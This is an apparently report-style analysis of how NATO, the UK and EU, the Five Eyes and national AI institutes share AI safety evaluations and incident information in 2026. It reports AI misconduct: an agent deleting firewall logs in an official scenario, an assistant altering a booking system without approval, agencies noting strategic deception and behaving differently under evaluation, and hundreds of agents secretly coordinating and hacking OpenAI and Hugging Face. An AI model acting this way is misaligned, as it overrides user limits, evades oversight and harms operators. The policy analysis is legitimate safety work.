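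In 2023 NATO's Science and Technology Organization, a research network of more than 6,000 scientists, started two exploratory teams led by staff of MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. One worked on adopting AI faster and the other on threats to a coalition's AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. Christina Liaghati, a leader of the second team, argued for sharing in a MITRE article, saying that "no one is going to solve AI assurance and security in a silo." More than ten nations and NATO bodies backed the teams, DefenseScoop reported, and NATO intended to use their findings in its next strategy update.

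Countries join these teams when the subject matches their priorities, so a useful group can form without all 32 members. NATO's summary of the revised strategy doesn't mention the teams' findings, and it's hard to tell from outside what difference they made.

### "Powerful AI models" at the Ankara summit

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, about a week after Washington lifted an export order that had barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, which cites Politico, Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. European governments wanted access to the model, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. The White House had also limited OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved American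 companies.

By the time of the summit, Anthropic had widened access to the model by expanding Project Glasswing to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But having access to the model is different from seeing the results of American tests.

In the summit declaration (NATO, 2026), the leaders gave the subject half a sentence, writing that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They didn't say which models, who would test them, or whether every ally could have them.

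An official had told Politico beforehand that AI and cyber security would get only brief mentions. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus, and she expected the talks to happen on the sidelines. A US State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States wouldn't "alienate them" over access, which NATO membership doesn't guarantee.

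The allies may have agreed on more than the declaration's vague wording shows. Summit declarations are short, and this one also had to cover Ukraine, Iran and defence spending. Officials could have settled details in private. But the declaration gave a European ministry that wanted to use one of these models nothing to show Anthropic or an American licensing office.

### Access without published evaluations

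Four months later, on 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it works with NATO's Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a month. OpenAI had been considering a deal for NATO's unclassified networks since at least March, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*.

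The access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, so OpenAI's decision matters as well as NATO's. National agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, as does the digital ministry of Ukraine, which is not a NATO member.

The token count shows that people at NATO use the models heavily, but it doesn't measure how well anyone tested them. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak*, OpenAI stressed that it adheres to NATO's principle of responsible and secure AI use. A test report for each defined use would be the obvious evidence for that, but neither OpenAI nor NATO appears to have published one. The head of the NATO agency did say that its experience would help it "evaluate competing solutions", according to Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, but he was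 talking about costs and procurement.

At the NATO cyber defence centre's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026). People from several countries may therefore have seen the same agents fail in the same ways. The public accounts don't include scores or indicate whether participants could take the results home.

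Two EU bodies came closest to a shared evaluation. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, used several frontier models to check 27 software projects for flaws. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed about 84 of them (95%). This is useful evidence that the models' warnings are usually right, at least among those they assessed. It doesn't show how many flaws the models missed or how much they would help an attacker. OpenAI gave no separate figure for its own models.

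No public source shows a NATO body, or an ally acting through NATO, sharing an evaluation of Mythos or of the OpenAI models. Allies could have done so in secret, or shared evaluations outside NATO. Britain, for example, was able to evaluate Mythos early, and its AI Security Institute's tasks include briefing allied governments.

### Whether 32 members are too many

NATO's record so far fits the familiar argument that an alliance of 32 countries deciding by consensus will be good at agreeing on common wording and poor at sharing sensitive results. Any member can block a text, so negotiators look for terms that no member objects to. Sharing results becomes riskier as more governments receive them. If, for illustration, each recipient government had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, sending it to two allies would carry about a 2% risk of a leak, and sending it to 31 would carry about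 27%. An American official who has to justify each disclosure will notice that added risk.

But the argument overstates NATO's progress on a shared vocabulary. The certification standard that was supposed to supply one for checking AI projects is nearly three years late, judging by public information.

It is also too pessimistic about results. Six countries can set up a testing range, and about ten can back a research team, without waiting for the rest. NATO members have also exchanged safety information about munitions and aircraft for decades, so the alliance's size and need for consensus don't prevent every kind of technical sharing.

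The main counter-argument is interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together. Allies that fight together will use the outputs of one another's models whether or not they have seen the test reports. A Dutch headquarters might receive a Spanish model's warning about an approaching vehicle and have a minute to decide what to do. If its own model disagrees, the staff need to know how often each model is wrong. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* also warns that AI systems could give commanders conflicting pictures of the same battlefield.

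Common standards also save a lot of work. Without them, NATO's 32 members would have to negotiate data labels and test formats in 496 separate pairs, so the alliance's size is an advantage here. Under the Alliance Digital Strategy, countries that join NATO's operational networks have to follow common rules. The strategy also calls for consistent data labelling and for interoperability standards that machines can test against.

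This is a good reason to expect more sharing about narrow military models, but a weaker one for frontier models, because two headquarters can exchange messages without knowing whether a commercial model could help someone attack a power station. Interoperability also doesn't guarantee that test results are shared along with the data. The Dutch headquarters can display the Spanish warning correctly without knowing the false-alarm rate.

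Like Britain in the water-plant example, NATO could avoid some of the disclosure problem by testing the models itself, since its communications agency already has access to OpenAI's. The tests would use few tokens compared with 300 billion a month, and would give smaller members, many of which have no testing institute, results to read before they buy.

European countries might still face two sets of tests, one from NATO and one from the EU. NATO puts interoperability first, while the EU puts more weight on sovereignty and control over critical technology, according to GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence*, which warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between the two. Twenty-three NATO members also belong to the EU and can try to keep the two systems compatible from inside both. Britain left the EU in 2020, so it has to do this through agreements with the EU.

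## Britain and the European Union: a defence partnership beside a separate AI law

Britain and the EU have two channels that could carry AI safety information. Their Security and Defence Partnership of May 2025 covers military AI but doesn't require anyone to report failures in such systems. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but it excludes military AI and restricts what the Commission may share with countries outside the EU, including Britain.

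### What the partnership promises

Only one of the partnership's 62 paragraphs mentions AI. In the text published by the UK government, the two sides promise to "exchange on security and resilience of emerging disruptive technologies", including international efforts to govern the responsible use of AI in defence. The wording refers to discussion, and the paragraph doesn't mention test results, models or incident data.

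The partnership is a political agreement, so none of its wording creates a legal duty. It uses "will" where a treaty would normally use "shall". Some of its promises are firmer than others, though.

| Subject | Wording | What each side can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign and security policy | Dialogues every six months | Regular meetings of senior politicians |
| AI and other new technology | "will exchange on" | Talks, with no timetable |
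| Cyber threats | "regular exchanges" | Talks, which already take place every year |
| Threat assessments, including classified ones | "will strengthen co-operation" | Some actual documents, if their owner agrees |
| Faster exchange of classified information | "will explore additional measures" | Discussion of whether to do it |
| Lending each other staff | "will explore the possibility" | Discussion of whether to do it |

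The line on threat assessments is probably the most useful for AI safety. A finding that criminals could use a certain model to break into water plants is a threat assessment, so officials could share it without negotiating anything new.

The cyber talks could also cover frontier models. Niestadt (2026) counts three formal cyber dialogues between December 2023 and December 2025 in *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a research note for the European Parliament. At the third, officials exchanged views on threats and updates on policy and on crisis-coordination mechanisms, according to the EEAS's *EU-UK*. Officials could discuss a model's hacking ability under any of those headings, but an exchange of views would provide much less information than a test report.

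### The SAFE fund and the November 2026 summit

In the partnership, Britain and the EU also promised to "explore" British involvement in EU defence initiatives. The largest of these is Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which lends up to €150 billion, mainly for joint arms purchases. Talks on British participation collapsed on 28 November 2025 over the entry fee. According to techUK's *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update* (2025), the EU first asked for €4.5 billion to €6.5 billion and then lowered its demand, while Britain offered only "millions".

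Britain was still outside SAFE a year later. On 29 October 2026 the Commission invited member states to apply for a second round of loans worth €21.3 billion, with priority for air defence, drones and ammunition (The Brussels Times, *EU's €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). A few days later Britain's defence minister, Wes Streeting, said he was open to joining a successor programme if the terms were right (B.T., *EU og Storbritannien arbejder på styrket forsvarssamarbejde før topmøde*, 2026). Modern Diplomacy's *Britain Has a Seat at Europe's Table* (2026) called that successor the "real test" of the relationship. In July 2026, however, the Prime Minister's Office had announced that British firms could compete for contracts under a separate €90 billion EU loan for Ukraine (*Prime Minister secures Ukraine defence deal backing British jobs and industry*,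 2026).

Britain's absence from SAFE probably matters very little for frontier models, because SAFE is a fund for buying equipment. It may matter more for narrow military AI. Countries that buy a drone together have to agree on what its software must do and how to test it, and each normally sees the results. Britain could have learned about European models through joint purchases, much as AUKUS partners learn about one another's models through joint trials.

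The leaders said at their second summit, on 20 November 2026, that they "are implementing" the partnership, according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). Yicai's *英欧峰会发表联合声明 宣布深化贸易能源和安全合作* (2026) lists support for Ukraine, the defence industry, maritime security, cyber security and hybrid threats as the main security commitments.

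### Could AISI send the Commission a classified evaluation?

It could, under the security-of-information agreement that Britain and the EU concluded in 2020. Suppose AISI finds that a model can guide an unskilled attacker through shutting down a gas network, and classifies its report as UK SECRET. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021) sets out what happens next:

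1. AISI decides whether it wants to share the report, which the agreement doesn't oblige it to do.
2. AISI checks that the recipient qualifies. The agreement applies to six EU institutions and offices, including the Commission. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, so it qualifies too.
3. British and Commission security officials agree that the Commission can protect the report. On the British side this is the job of the National Security Authority in the Cabinet Office, AISI's own department.
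4. AISI sends the report to the Commission's central registry, with encryption if it goes electronically. It can't send it straight to a colleague in the AI Office.
5. The Commission gives it the same protection as its own SECRET documents. The need-to-know rule applies, and readers must have a security clearance or an equivalent authorisation.

A less sensitive report, marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, could reach more people, because the agreement's specific rule on clearances starts at a higher level.

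If the report contains American secrets, AISI needs American consent before sending it. If it contains information from the British defence ministry, the ministry must endorse the reason for sending it, according to its *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021).

Under the agreement, the AI Office would also need Britain's written consent to give the report to a contractor or to ENISA, an EU agency that isn't one of the six recipients. The rule on contractors matters because the Commission relies partly on outside help. In 2025 it advertised about €9 million of contracts for technical assistance with AI safety, including evaluations.

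The most awkward limit may be that the recipient can use the information only for the purposes for which Britain provided it. If AISI sent the report as a warning about gas networks, the AI Office couldn't use it as evidence for fining the developer unless Britain agreed. The office could run its own test instead, but lawyers could argue over whether choosing that test because of the British report was a forbidden use.

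AISI has a good reason to insist on such a limit. Developers let it test their models voluntarily, and they might offer less access if they expected the results to reach a regulator that can fine them. But a regulator might prefer not to receive a report of a serious danger if it can't act on it. AISI could avoid much of this problem by asking the developer's permission in advance, or by sending the AI Office the test method so that it can produce its own results.

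The law therefore seems a smaller obstacle than the developers' trust. There is no public sign that AISI has ever sent the Commission a classified evaluation.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The act also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

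The word "exclusively" narrows the act's military exemption. A model that only finds ships for a navy is outside the act. A general-purpose model that a company sells to banks, schools and a defence ministry is still covered, so the developer can't escape its duties by finding one military customer. But if the ministry builds a targeting system on that model, the targeting system is exempt. If that system fails, the act doesn't require the ministry to tell the AI Office, and the defence partnership doesn't require it to tell Britain.

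EU lawmakers amended the act, with the changes taking effect in July 2026. The Commission had proposed them in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The best-known change postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that manage critical infrastructure. The Commission's proposal did not change the military exclusion, the duty to report incidents with the most capable models, or the article on confidentiality, so these probably still read as they did in 2024.

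### One incident report and its readers

Suppose an AI agent at a Belgian waterworks ignores a pressure limit and wrecks the pumps. The agent runs on an American developer's frontier model, which several British water companies also use.

Article 55 of the act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to property, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. If a town's water pumps are wrecked and it goes without water for two days, the disruption might not count as irreversible, because engineers can restore the supply, but the damage to the pumps should count as serious harm to property.

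The deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice, which most large developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused. A signatory has two days to send its first report if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and 15 days if the model has damaged property. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports, which would be useful to British water companies, should describe what happened, the harm, the likely cause and the developer's planned response.

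Article 78, on confidentiality, governs who may read the report. It requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests. Staff in the AI Office who handle the case can read the report, and so can the Belgian authority if it receives a copy. The office may also consult independent experts, who must keep the contents confidential. Journalists and researchers can request the report under the EU's law on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or public security.

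The Commission may show confidential information to a country outside the EU, on these conditions:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It is consistent with the relevant international and trade agreements.
- The recipient is a "regulatory authority" of that country.
- The Commission or a member state has a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection.

At least the last two are a problem for Britain. AISI tests models but doesn't regulate anyone, so it may not be an eligible recipient even if the Commission wants to help. A bill introduced in the House of Lords in March 2025 would create a central British AI authority, but Niestadt reports that it has made little progress. For now, Britain might have to nominate an existing regulator, such as the drinking water regulator, which may have no staff who can interpret the report.

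The security-of-information agreement doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only classified information and an ordinary incident report is confidential but unclassified. The Commission could classify the report if disclosure would harm the interests of the EU or its members, and the agreement would then protect it. But fewer people in Brussels would then read it, and AISI still might not count as a regulatory authority.

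A new arrangement would therefore be needed, most likely between the Commission and a British regulator. In May 2024 the Commission department that contains the AI Office signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to support enforcement of the two sides' laws on online platforms. Niestadt describes plans for joint training, expert dialogues and studies. The arrangement wasn't written for AI incidents, but it shows that the Commission can make working arrangements with a British regulator without a new treaty.

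Personal data in the report shouldn't be a serious obstacle. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decisions allowing personal data to flow to Britain, and they run until 27 December 2031.

London could learn what happened more quickly in two ways. Article 78 allows the AI Office to issue a warning that leaves out the confidential details. The developer can also send AISI the same report on the same day, because Article 78 restricts the authorities, not the company's use of its own information. The company would only have to respect its contract with the Belgian waterworks. So whether London hears within days probably depends more on the developer than on either government.

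### What each side has to offer

The EU is still building its capacity to test frontier models. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that included lawyers, economists and policy specialists. techUK's *EU Commission publishes action plan on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* describes a Commission plan to have a secure platform for testing AI by the end of 2026 and an EU evaluation capacity operating in 2027.

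France has its own national body, INESIA, which the government launched in early 2025 as a partnership of existing organisations. Its members are the national cyber security agency, the computing institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The French secretariat for defence and national security helps steer it.

| | AISI | AI Office | INESIA |
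|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not technical | Draws on its members' staff |
| Testing | Already tests leading models | Relies partly on contractors, with EU capacity due in 2027 | Uses its members' laboratories and experts |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand access by law | No legal power to demand access |

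The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate, but it has more experience testing unreleased models than the AI Office does.

AISI could therefore offer the AI Office tested methods and people who know how to run them, and the AI Office could offer AISI incident data that Britain has no legal power to collect. Sharing methods would be the easiest place to start because it requires no confidentiality arrangement.

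INESIA belongs to France, an EU member state, so the EU-wide agreement on classified information does not cover it. To send INESIA a classified evaluation, AISI would need to use an arrangement between Britain and France, which the EU agreement leaves unchanged.

### No public arrangement between AISI and the AI Office

Niestadt writes that Britain and the EU collaborate on AI safety and security through AISI and the AI Office, and that the two sides have contributed to international safety reports and worked on shared approaches to measuring advanced AI. The note describes the arrangement with Ofcom in some detail but doesn't name a formal one between AISI and the AI Office, and none appears to be public.

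Britain has been more willing to make arrangements with individual countries. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, covers information on frontier AI risks, as well as possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Britain and Germany have agreed to work more closely on research, testing and standards for advanced AI, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. More broadly, Britain has signed new bilateral treaties with France and Germany since July 2024, as CER's *EU-UK relations* (2026) notes.

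The difference may arise partly because the AI Office is a regulator, which makes it a riskier partner for an institute that depends on developers' goodwill. Officials have also had many other issues to negotiate. In December 2025 the government listed energy, youth exchanges, education and law enforcement among its current talks (UK Parliament, *Statement on UK-EU Relations*, 2025).

Northern Ireland could force some contact between Britain and the EU, because it still follows many EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit deal for the region. DSIT says the two sides have been discussing what the AI Act means for that deal. If parts of the act applied there, a British authority might have to enforce them, and would then have a better claim to see some of the reports.

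A proposed UK-EU "digital partnership" covering cyber security and AI may offer a more direct route. Shepherd (2026) described the proposal in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* three days after the November summit. Before the two sides could use the partnership to share incident reports, it would need to include a confidentiality arrangement and name a British authority that the Commission accepts as a regulator.

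## The Five Eyes: public warnings and private channels

The Five Eyes countries already have the kind of secure channels that Britain and the EU would have to set up for AI incident reports. Their cyber security agencies also publish joint advice. The agencies issued guidance on AI agents in May 2026 and a warning about frontier models in June, while ministers and officials exchanged other information in private.

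### The May guidance on AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions with little supervision, such as sending emails or changing files. On 1 May, six agencies from the five countries published their guidance on agents, according to CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that it was the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically about agents.

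The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) mainly advises using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access. The agencies describe five kinds of risk and illustrate each with an invented scenario. In one, a company uses an agent to install software updates and lets it change files across the system. An insider who is not on the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that investigators would need after an attack.

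Defenders can act on the agencies' advice immediately. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, keeping it from writing to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The guidance contains much more advice than evidence, with no named incidents or test results. The agencies write that some AI systems have shown a "capacity for strategic deception", but they don't say which systems or how often. A bank would want to know both before choosing a system. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Outside researchers have published evidence of both problems, so secrecy doesn't explain the missing details.

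The agencies acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's results and that tests only partly reflect real conditions, which can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They ask researchers and security staff to share evaluation findings but include none of their own.

They also acknowledge that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Organisations that already use agents this way get a long list of safeguards but no clear answer on whether to withdraw the agents.

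In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the guidance to a real case. An AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The harm was small, but the case provides incident data with a known mechanism. ABC News made the case public, and the agency published its notice the next day.

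### The June warning about frontier models

On 22 June the heads of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed company boards and executives in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, warns more specifically that frontier AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities at "unprecedented speed and scale".

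The heads recommended connecting fewer systems to the outside world, installing security updates faster, dealing with software its maker no longer supports, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for breaches. They admitted that these steps "are not new". Most organisations should take all five whether or not the prediction is right.

The timeline matters more for expensive decisions. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old records system this year or in four years needs some idea of how likely an attack is and how soon it might come. The heads gave no figures, model names, test results or sources, and they didn't say how many months they meant by "months".

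They could have cited public evidence. In April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said AISI's evaluation had shown that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Mentioning that evaluation would have revealed no secrets and would have given the hospital's security staff somewhere to start.

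The June statement also partly conflicts with the May guidance. Seven weeks after advising organisations to limit agents to low-risk work, the agencies urged them to use AI to find flaws and respond to attacks faster. A hospital can follow both if the AI finds and prepares a missing update and a person approves the installation. But waiting for approval slows the patching that the agency heads wanted to speed up, and they didn't discuss how to balance speed with human approval.

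### What the ministers discussed in Sydney

The five countries' interior and security ministers meet as the Five Country Ministerial. They met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, and their communiqué has a short section on AI. In it, the Five Country Ministerial (2026) used three verbs that mean quite different things:

- The ministers "committed" to work more closely with industry, including on "enabling timely access to frontier models".
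- They "discussed" which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny".
- They "shared lessons" from national tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials talk through an invented crisis.

The ministers therefore did not commit to identifying the characteristics that call for more scrutiny, although some commentary has suggested they did. The communiqué lists no such characteristics, though the ability to break into computer systems would be an obvious candidate. The ministers may have agreed on a list in private, or disagreed about every item.

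The commitment on access is firmer, but it does not specify who would get access (governments, security companies or hospitals, for example) or what "timely" means. It is also a commitment to work with industry. The United States did not promise the other four countries that it would permit exports of its companies' models.

The only AI safety knowledge that the ministers reported exchanging was the lessons from the exercises. An exercise might show that nobody in government knows whom to call at an AI company at night, or that no minister has the legal power to take a dangerous model offline. Lessons like these would help Japan or Kenya as much as Canada. Many of them probably don't need to be secret, but the communiqué doesn't include any.

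The focus on models is new. The Five Country Ministerial (2024) treated AI mainly as a tool for criminals and hostile states, and the Five Country Ministerial (2025) barely discussed it.

| Year | Main concern about AI | What the ministers shared or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Its use for disinformation, malware, terrorist content and child abuse material | Information on how each government manages AI risks, and work on international standards |
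| 2025 | No separate section, only mentions under borders, child abuse and counter-terrorism | Nothing about access to models or scrutiny of them |
| 2026 | Risks from models themselves, as well as misuse | Work with industry on access, and lessons from exercises |

In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) called the practical focus on access "very unusual" and took it as an acknowledgement that the intelligence services depend on private companies. He is probably right that they do, but the ministers wrote nothing about their services' capabilities. Anthropic also sells access to such models.

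### Britain and Canada: two civilian institutes and an intelligence channel

The clearest public link between the Five Eyes and AI safety testing is the partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office announced that the two governments would share more information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, but have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

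The 2026 announcement is weaker on staff exchanges than the one the UK and Canada made two years earlier. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) said the two countries would "put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments, and would share computing power. It did not mention the Five Eyes, but the connection is older than the 2026 announcement. Before Canada had its own institute, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology minister, promised to "share information around the testing and the results" with Canada and noted that both countries belonged to the Five Eyes, The Logic reported. The 2026 announcement mentions evaluation methods but not results, though results could presumably be shared as "sensitive reporting".

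Both institutes have good reasons to want an intelligence channel, although neither is an intelligence agency. Canada's is part of the innovation ministry, according to the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026).

Some findings are too dangerous to send by email. If AISI discovers that a model can reliably break into a widely used hospital records system, its report could help attackers until the system's manufacturer fixes the flaw. The institutes can share such a report through existing Five Eyes channels, so they don't have to build their own.

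Intelligence can also help the institutes decide what to test, because it may show who is trying to use the capabilities that evaluations find. If an agency learns that a criminal group is using a particular model against hospitals, the institutes can try the same misuse in tests and look for safeguards that would stop it.

Developers might like the arrangement because a secure channel makes their test results less likely to reach a competitor. But GCHQ, the parent body of Britain's cyber security agency, and the American NSA also break into foreign computers, so they sometimes have a reason to keep a flaw secret. A developer would want to know whether either agency can read the report.

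In the announcement, the governments didn't say who could read a report sent through a Five Eyes channel, or name the channels. A marking on the report could limit it to Britain and Canada or let all five countries read it. One existing forum is the "Ottawa 5", where the five countries discuss cyber policy and emerging technology, according to the Foreign Interference Commission's *Inventory of ongoing Canada-UK bilateral and multilateral engagement on national security issues*. It seems better suited to policy talks than to passing on test reports.

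### What the channel costs with other partners

Canada and Britain also cooperate on AI safety with governments outside the Five Eyes. In July 2026 the Canadian institute signed an agreement with its South Korean counterpart to exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with France and Germany as well as Canada.

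Suppose AISI sends the Canadian institute a secret report about the hospital flaw, and Korean hospitals use the same records system. Under originator control, the Canadians need British consent to tell the Koreans, and American consent too if the report draws on American intelligence. The Canadians could run their own test instead, but choosing that one out of hundreds might reveal what the British report contained.

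A confidential joint evaluation would create the same problem from the start, because Canada would need Britain's agreement to share even the results its own staff produced. The Koreans may share less in return if they suspect that the Canadians are holding back their most important findings.

The institutes can limit these drawbacks by using the intelligence channel only when they need it. They can share much of their work, including most evaluation methods, under ordinary agreements, and Australia, Britain and Canada each now have one with the other two. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian Government separately announced that Australia and Canada had agreed to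 exchange methods, tools and evaluations. Canada has also pledged $1 million to AISI's Alignment Project, an international research fund, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

For a report that does need the secure channel, AISI could write a second version without the intelligence source or the details of the attack, and clear it for other partners immediately. This would take perhaps an hour while the report is fresh, but much longer if Korea asked for it six months later and officials had to work out which sentences were sensitive.

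### Can outsiders check the advice?

The best argument for sharing intelligence secretly among five countries is that everyone else benefits from it. A small company in Kenya can't investigate foreign intelligence services, but it can read, for free, the joint advice of six agencies that do. If the agencies published their sources, attackers would learn which of their methods the agencies had discovered, and the agencies might lose those sources.

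It is hard to tell how much secret information contributed to the 2026 publications. The May guidance refers readers to public catalogues of AI attacks, and a competent outside team could probably have written most of it. Secret information may still have helped the agencies decide which risks to emphasise. The number of signatures offers only limited reassurance, because all six agencies may have relied on the same American report.

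Outsiders can check practical advice without knowing the secrets. The Kenyan company can set up an agent on a test machine, ask it to delete the logs and see what happens. It can't run a similar test on the claim that frontier models will transform cyber attacks within months.

Later events gave the agencies' alarm some support. In July, as Clark recounts, hundreds of OpenAI's agents secretly built a system for communicating with each other and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident also exposed a gap in the May guidance, which had warned of "large-scale coordinated misbehaviour" by agents, but mainly as something an outside attacker would cause. These agents organised themselves. Outsiders can compare the incident with the guidance because independent investigators published details of it.

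The agencies could make their warnings easier to check without exposing any source. They could run the log-deletion scenario on several commercial AI agents and publish how often the agents complied, omitting product names if they worried about helping attackers choose targets. The scenario is invented and already public, so the results would not reveal what the agencies know from intelligence.

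## The network of national AI institutes: a civilian channel among mostly allied states

The civilian institutes that test AI models run tests together and publish the scores, much of the code and some of their own mistakes, while the Five Eyes cyber agencies publish joint advice that contains no test results.

National AI institutes cooperate through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members aim to agree on how to measure what advanced AI can do, so that one country's testers can understand and repeat another's work.

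In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The network's work has also shifted a little. In 2025 it mostly tested whether models refuse harmful requests, while its first guidance under the new name is mainly about measuring capabilities.

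### One model, three institutes, different scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results:

| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
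|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The gap in maths came from differences in the teams' software. After exchanging code and logs, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answer in different ways. If a limit cuts off an answer before the last line, the software marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after debugging.

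The gap in reading comprehension scores came from how the testers prompted the model, not from a bug. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the British and Singaporeans gave it basic instructions. All three scores are legitimate, but the American score measures how well the model does with expert help, and the other two measure how well it does without it.

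The British and American reading scores differ by 9.4 points, more than ten times their stated margins of error combined. Those margins don't cover the choice of set-up. A minister who saw only the British score would have thought the model clearly weaker than an American colleague did, and neither could have known this from the error bars. An ally's score is therefore of limited use unless the method is shared with it.

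The institutes chose old, easy benchmarks because they wanted to try out the process of joint testing. The results are still the best public evidence of how much national institutes differ on the same test, though they come from one model and two benchmarks. In the later exercises, the institutes mostly divided up the work.

### Ten languages and a lenient judge

The next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, piracy and jailbreaking. Singapore ran them in ten languages on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, but the main findings don't include how much their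 scores differed from Singapore's.

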